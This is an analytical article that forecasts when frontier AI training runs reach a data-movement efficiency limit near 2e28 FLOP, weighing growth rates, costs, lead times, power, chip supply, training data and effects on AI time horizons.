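The years after GPT-3 are a test of how much this omission matters. The 170-fold gap between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra is of the same order as the gap in the 2028 forecast. The table applies the date formula to the two growth rates that Epoch AI estimated from earlier models alone. The rates' 90% intervals were 5.9–8.0× for frontier models and 2.7–3.8× for notable models.

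| Rate fitted to models before GPT-3 | Central date for 5e25 FLOP | Dates from the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, 6.9× | January 2023 | November 2022 to April 2023 |
| Notable models, 3.2× | October 2024 | March 2024 to July 2025 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | |

Both intervals missed the actual date. The interval for notable models began only about three months too late, which an error in the estimate for Gemini Ultra could explain. The interval for frontier models ended eight months too early. The central dates were each off by ten or eleven months. That is a respectable result for a forecast of three and a half years, but the errors were several times larger than the intervals implied.

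A change in the trend is often hard to tell from scatter while it is happening. One small model such as GPT-5 could be scatter, but Epoch AI saw GPT-5 as part of a broader pattern of slower growth than expected. Several small models in a row may mean that developers have changed how they use their chips.

The distinction greatly affects the date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is an open forecasting question about whether any developer will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. Suppose the first such run came only on the closing date, 17 months behind the 4.2× line. That would be compatible with either a one-off delay or a new, slower trend. If the delay were a one-off and growth resumed at 4.2× a year, runs would reach 2e28 in mid-2029. If it reflected a new trend, growth since Grok 4 would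 have been about 1.4× a year, and at that pace runs would reach 2e28 around 2035.

Better data at the end of 2026 might not show which growth rate is right either. Training compute would by then reach about 4e27 FLOP if it grew 4.2× a year from Grok 4's level, and about 1.4e27 if it grew 2× a year. The two figures differ by a factor of three, which is the margin of error Epoch AI gives for its most confident estimates. The margin is wider for a model whose developer discloses little. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a factor of nine, or about a year and a half of growth at 4.2× a year.

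### Which input matters most

The limit contributes most of the uncertainty in the date, even under generous assumptions about how well it is known. Suppose that the limit is accurate to within a factor of 10, the size of the starting run to within a factor of 3 and the next record's distance from the trend to within a factor of 2, and that the growth rate has its published interval. For the 100-fold gap, these errors shift the date by 1.6, 0.8, 0.5 and about 0.35 years, respectively. If they are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.9 years in either direction. Knowing the limit exactly would reduce this to about one year, whereas knowing the growth rate exactly would reduce it by less than two weeks.

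This calculation does not allow for a change in the trend, and there is no agreed margin for one. If growth slows to 2× a year after Grok 4, the date moves 2.8 years later, a larger shift than a tenfold error in the limit causes at the original rate. The two effects compound, because raising the limit adds more time when growth is slower. The table shows the dates for several combinations of growth rate and limit, all starting from 5e26 FLOP in July 2025.

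| Limit | 5× a year | 4.2× a year | 3× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e27 FLOP | mid-2026 | mid-2026 | late 2026 | mid-2027 |
| 2e28 FLOP | late 2027 | early 2028 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 2e29 FLOP | early 2029 | late 2029 | late 2030 | early 2034 |
| 3e30 FLOP | late 2030 | mid-2031 | mid-2033 | early 2038 |

If the limit is 2e28 FLOP, any growth rate from 3× to 5× a year puts the date within about a year of early 2028. Varying the limit within the range that the evidence allows, with growth held at 4.2× a year, moves the date between 2026 and 2031. Measuring past growth more precisely would therefore improve the forecast only a little. It would help much more to measure how large a batch can usefully get in models far bigger than those tested so far, or what utilization developers achieve on the newest racks.

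## Limits that could slow growth first

The 2028 date assumes that training compute keeps growing until data movement limits it. Some developer must therefore have enough time, money, chips, electricity and data for a run of 2e28 FLOP by about 2028. On current evidence, none of these requirements rules out a run of that size, though most look likely to slow growth after 2028.

### Training duration

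The training time of the leading language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects this to stop near nine months, most likely in 2027. The reason is opportunity cost. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If progress makes each day of training *G* times as productive every year, a run of *d* years that ends on that date achieves an amount proportional to

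*d* / *G*^*d*

This is greatest when *d* is 1 / ln(*G*). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and chips' price-performance improves 1.35× a year. Together these make *G* about 4, so the best length is 8.6 months.

The estimate is imprecise because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it between 2× and 6× a year, so the best length for a training run could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months, and runs could reach it at any time from August 2025 to September 2029. Rising budgets are another reason to delay a run, since one that starts later can use more chips. If budgets grew 2.4× a year, the formula would give a best length of just over five months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

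Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites recent reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. But *Scaling Intelligence*, the Electric Power Research Institute's 2025 white paper on electricity demand, puts current runs at over 100 days and assumes they will lengthen by 10–20% a year. If two months is right, longer runs have already stopped adding to compute growth, well before 2027.

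Longer runs would also raise the efficiency limit, which grows with the square of the training time, while the compute a given cluster can supply grows only in proportion to it. The limit is 2e28 FLOP for three months of training, about 9e27 for two months and 1.8e29 for nine.

If training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow more slowly, but the largest runs would approach the efficiency limit faster, because the limit rises with run duration. If compute grows 5× a year and duration 1.4×, the limit nearly doubles each year, so the ratio between the limit and the compute of the largest runs shrinks by a factor of only 2.6. If duration stays fixed, compute grows 3.6× a year, but the limit doesn't change, so the ratio shrinks by the full factor of 3.6.

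### Money

Nesov argues that funding limits will end the current pace of compute growth around 2028 or 2029. By his estimate, a leading training system in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. The system planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, costs $22–35 billion and could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. In two years, the cost rose about sixfold and the compute about 14-fold.

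Another two years at that pace would raise the cost to about $150 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. By 2030 it would be $900 billion. He thinks companies would then have to pool their resources or stop scaling, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he puts at 2.2× every two years.

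He estimates that a $140 billion system in 2028 could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP, two and a half times the efficiency limit. A run at the limit, 2e28 FLOP, would need only about $56 billion of the same hardware, so his figures don't imply that money runs out first. But if companies spent no more than they did on their 2026 systems, runs would take about four years to grow from 4e27 to 2e28 FLOP through better price-performance alone.

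Such a refusal looks unlikely in the near term, given the companies' finances in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. A company with that budget could afford a $56 billion system, because the system would last several years and do other work besides one training run.

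In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might keep funding AI scaling if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's revenue passed that annual rate in early 2026. A company's total revenue isn't quite the same test as one model's first-year revenue, but it is similar evidence that investors may continue.

The case for a slowdown after 2028 is stronger. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, increasing training compute 4× a year would require this spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed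 up economic growth dramatically.

### Construction time

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for buildings, power stations and chip factories. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, the period between planning a new model and deploying it. The table shows the constraint Epoch AI expects to matter most at each level of investment.

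| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

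Longer lead times slow growth because investors don't know what larger models will earn. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to check the returns from each step before funding the next. The longer a step takes to produce a product, the later the next decision comes. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. After accounting for lead times, Epoch AI moved that date to around 2035.

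The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's headline figure is a year per tenfold increase, but it also gives its estimate as eight months and accepts that four months is plausible. Projects vary widely in how long they take. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will have taken four or five years if it opens in 2029 or 2030 as planned. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, or start building before the previous model has shown a return.

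So far, spending hasn't slowed. Epoch AI based its forecast on growth of about 2.2× in OpenAI's compute spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI then planned to triple its spending in 2026. This is some evidence against the forecast, but it isn't decisive, because data centres that opened in 2026 reflect decisions made one to three years earlier, and the longest lead times apply to investments several times larger.

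### How much of its hardware a developer can give to one run

Lead times limit how many chips a developer has, but the size of its largest training run also depends on the share of those chips it uses. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if developers used a larger share of their chips for training, even while their total stock grew more slowly.

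Companies' stocks of computing hardware are easier to estimate than the training compute of individual models. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted such figures into the equivalent number of H100s, though it calls the results more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
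|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million in operation |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million that Meta owned |

A run at the efficiency limit of 2e28 FLOP would need about 6 million H100s for three months at the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4× a year. If that continues, OpenAI will have nearly 7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and about 27 million a year later. The run would take almost all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026, but less than a quarter of its larger stock at the end of 2027.

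Giving a quarter of its chips to one run would be a large but not extreme commitment for OpenAI. At the end of 2025, a run on the 4.2× trend line would have needed about a fifth. OpenAI could therefore stay on the line by increasing its largest run in step with its total stock of chips. It is less clear whether it would choose to, since it also needs those chips for experiments and paying users.

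The world's supply of AI chips also leaves room for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. Its 2024 analysis put the maximum share for one run at about 26%, assuming that the best-equipped company owned a third of all AI chips and used 80% of those for training. If the largest run grew 5× a year without getting longer, while installed computing power grew 2.3× a year, the run's share would reach 26% in about three years, or around 2028. If installed computing power instead tripled each year, as it did in 2025, reaching that share would take more than four and a half years.

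The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. They could then grow no faster than the chip industry.

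### Power and chip supply

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several resources would allow by 2030. It concluded that 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is about where growth of 4× a year would lead. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

| Resource | Largest run by 2030 (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
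| Power across several regions | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |

Even the lowest of these figures is only a factor of two below the headline efficiency limit. But the table is for 2030, and a run that is possible by then might not be possible in 2028.

The largest training runs drew 100–150 megawatts in 2025. EPRI expects them to need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Its projection, for which Epoch AI prepared the graphs, takes compute growth of 4.2× a year and divides it by the growth in training duration and in energy efficiency to get the growth in power demand.

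The trend line crosses the efficiency limit in early 2028, so a training run at that point would need roughly 1–2 gigawatts of power. If runs don't get longer, scaling up from the 150 megawatts used for Grok 3, with EPRI's range for efficiency improvements, gives a higher figure of 2–3 gigawatts.

Leading companies should have that much. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its capacity will have grown about 2.5× a year since 2025, down from 3× a year over the previous two years. One site might not have enough power for a whole run, but developers can split training between sites.

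After 2028, electricity becomes a more serious constraint. In the United States, transmission lines typically take about ten years to build, new power stations have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI's main answer is that developers can pay for their own power supply. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, not counting permits, and by 2030 the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as its GPUs. EPRI expects AI data centres in the United States to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 by 2030, while Epoch AI had projected about 30 a year earlier.

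Epoch AI's figure for 2030 also depends on longer training runs. Training Llama 3 405B took about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. With all three changes, the run would need about 6 gigawatts, less than the 8 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected the best-supplied company to have. Without longer runs, it would need about 17 gigawatts.

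Chips have so far been more plentiful than Epoch AI's central projection required. The main bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC, Nvidia's chipmaker, joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow 30–100% a year. Its central estimate was that by 2030 one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run. If that were 26% of the world's stock, the stock would be equivalent to nearly 400 million H100s.

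By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million. Reaching 400 million by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 1.8× a year, slower than in 2025, when the stock tripled. Better chips account for part of that growth.

Supply is nevertheless tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and it suspects that purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the main cause. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, the developer of the largest known training run, trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus. xAI still plans a major expansion of Colossus 2, but the deal makes it harder to assume that xAI will be the company that continues the trend.

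### Training data

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e28 FLOP needs about 260 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens of text after deduplication, enough for a run of about 8e28 FLOP. The usable amount could be as low as 100 trillion, enough for only 3e27 FLOP, or as high as 3,000 trillion if developers could also use private text.

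These figures suggest that text will last until the efficiency limit, but with little to spare. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI said developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. Datasets have been growing 2.7× a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 300 trillion in 2027.

The calculation also depends on the Chinchilla rule, which developers often ignore. Nesov's estimates for a leading 2026 model give a ratio of about 130 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2e28 FLOP would need around 660 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole indexed web. Sparse models might also need more data for the same compute, perhaps enough that a run a tenth as large would exhaust the supply, though Epoch AI considers the scaling laws for these models poorly understood.

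Developers can work around a shortage of text by training on the same text several times or by adding images and video. Epoch AI estimates that images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens, although an image can be worth anything from 2 to 290 tokens of text. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

A developer can also use compute to generate new data, by having a model write many solutions to a problem and keeping those that pass a check. This works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating the data for a model would take as much compute as training on it, so total compute would double. It warns that models trained too heavily on their own output may get worse. Its 2030 range does not include synthetic data.

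The simplest response to a shortage of text would be to use less of it per parameter, though the model would perform somewhat worse. This also raises the efficiency limit, so a data shortage could postpone the data-movement problem.

### How a run can be feasible and still inefficient

Ege Erdil co-wrote both Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which estimated that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and the paper that puts the efficiency limit ten times lower. The two results are compatible because a training run can be feasible even when it is too large to be efficient.

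In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether developers could obtain the resources for larger training runs. The analysis included only one limit on data movement inside a cluster, the far-off limit set by latency. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that it left out losses from chips waiting for memory, although it expected these to matter before latency did. It also assumed that GPUs would reach about 40% of their rated speed at any scale, and it acknowledges in an appendix that this understates the number of GPUs needed because utilization gets worse as runs grow.

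Epoch AI calculated that a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would take 30 million H100 equivalents, costing around $200 billion at 2030 prices. Making up for the utilization lost beyond the efficiency limit would take roughly 50% to 75% more chips, raising the total to about 45 to 53 million and the cost to $300–350 billion. Epoch AI thought one developer might have 100 million H100 equivalents, so there would be enough chips for the run, but fewer companies would want to pay for it.

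Longer training could remove most of the conflict. Epoch AI allowed for runs of two to nine months, and at nine months the efficiency limit is 1.8e29 FLOP, almost exactly the size Epoch called feasible. Newer hardware would also raise the limit. The limit calculated for a Blackwell rack is about 2e29 FLOP even in three months, and the 2030 run would presumably use better hardware than that.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore show that large runs can be more expensive than the 2024 result implied, but they don't overturn it. A developer with 2024 hardware and a three-month deadline would pay at least 50% more for a run of 2e29 FLOP. One with newer racks or a longer deadline might pay little extra.

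### What a slowdown could do to AI progress

OpenAI's plans in 2025 implied that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect AI capabilities. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

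Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so algorithms improve steadily only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run, this gives

growth in time horizon = *e* × (growth in training compute + *r* × growth in experimental compute)

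Here *e* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same, and *r* measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. Because the time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that *e* must be constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use the same algorithms at several sizes. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between the families and benchmarks, or 95% after also correcting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8. Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks,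 and the fit levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projected compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

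The later dates come from extrapolating beyond OpenAI's projection, which was a spending plan from 2025. The researchers call the scenario "primarily illustrative" and offer an online tool for testing any other path for compute.

The model's most debatable assumption is that compute alone limits research. This rules out the possibility that AI systems could improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. If compute growth halved while the number of researchers kept growing, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that did the work of researchers could multiply much faster than people, and the model would then no longer apply.

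The evidence for a constant *e* is also thin, since it comes from two model families and a few years of steady growth. If the levelling-off in the test is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two. If growth in the time horizon sped up while growth in compute did not, the proportional relationship would instead predict too little growth in the time horizon.

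The slowdown in this forecast comes from spending, which affects both training and experiments. A data-movement limit would mainly affect the largest training runs, because most experiments are far smaller. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which *r* is about 0.95. Under their equation, growth in the time horizon would fall by about half if training compute stopped growing and experimental compute kept growing at its old pace.
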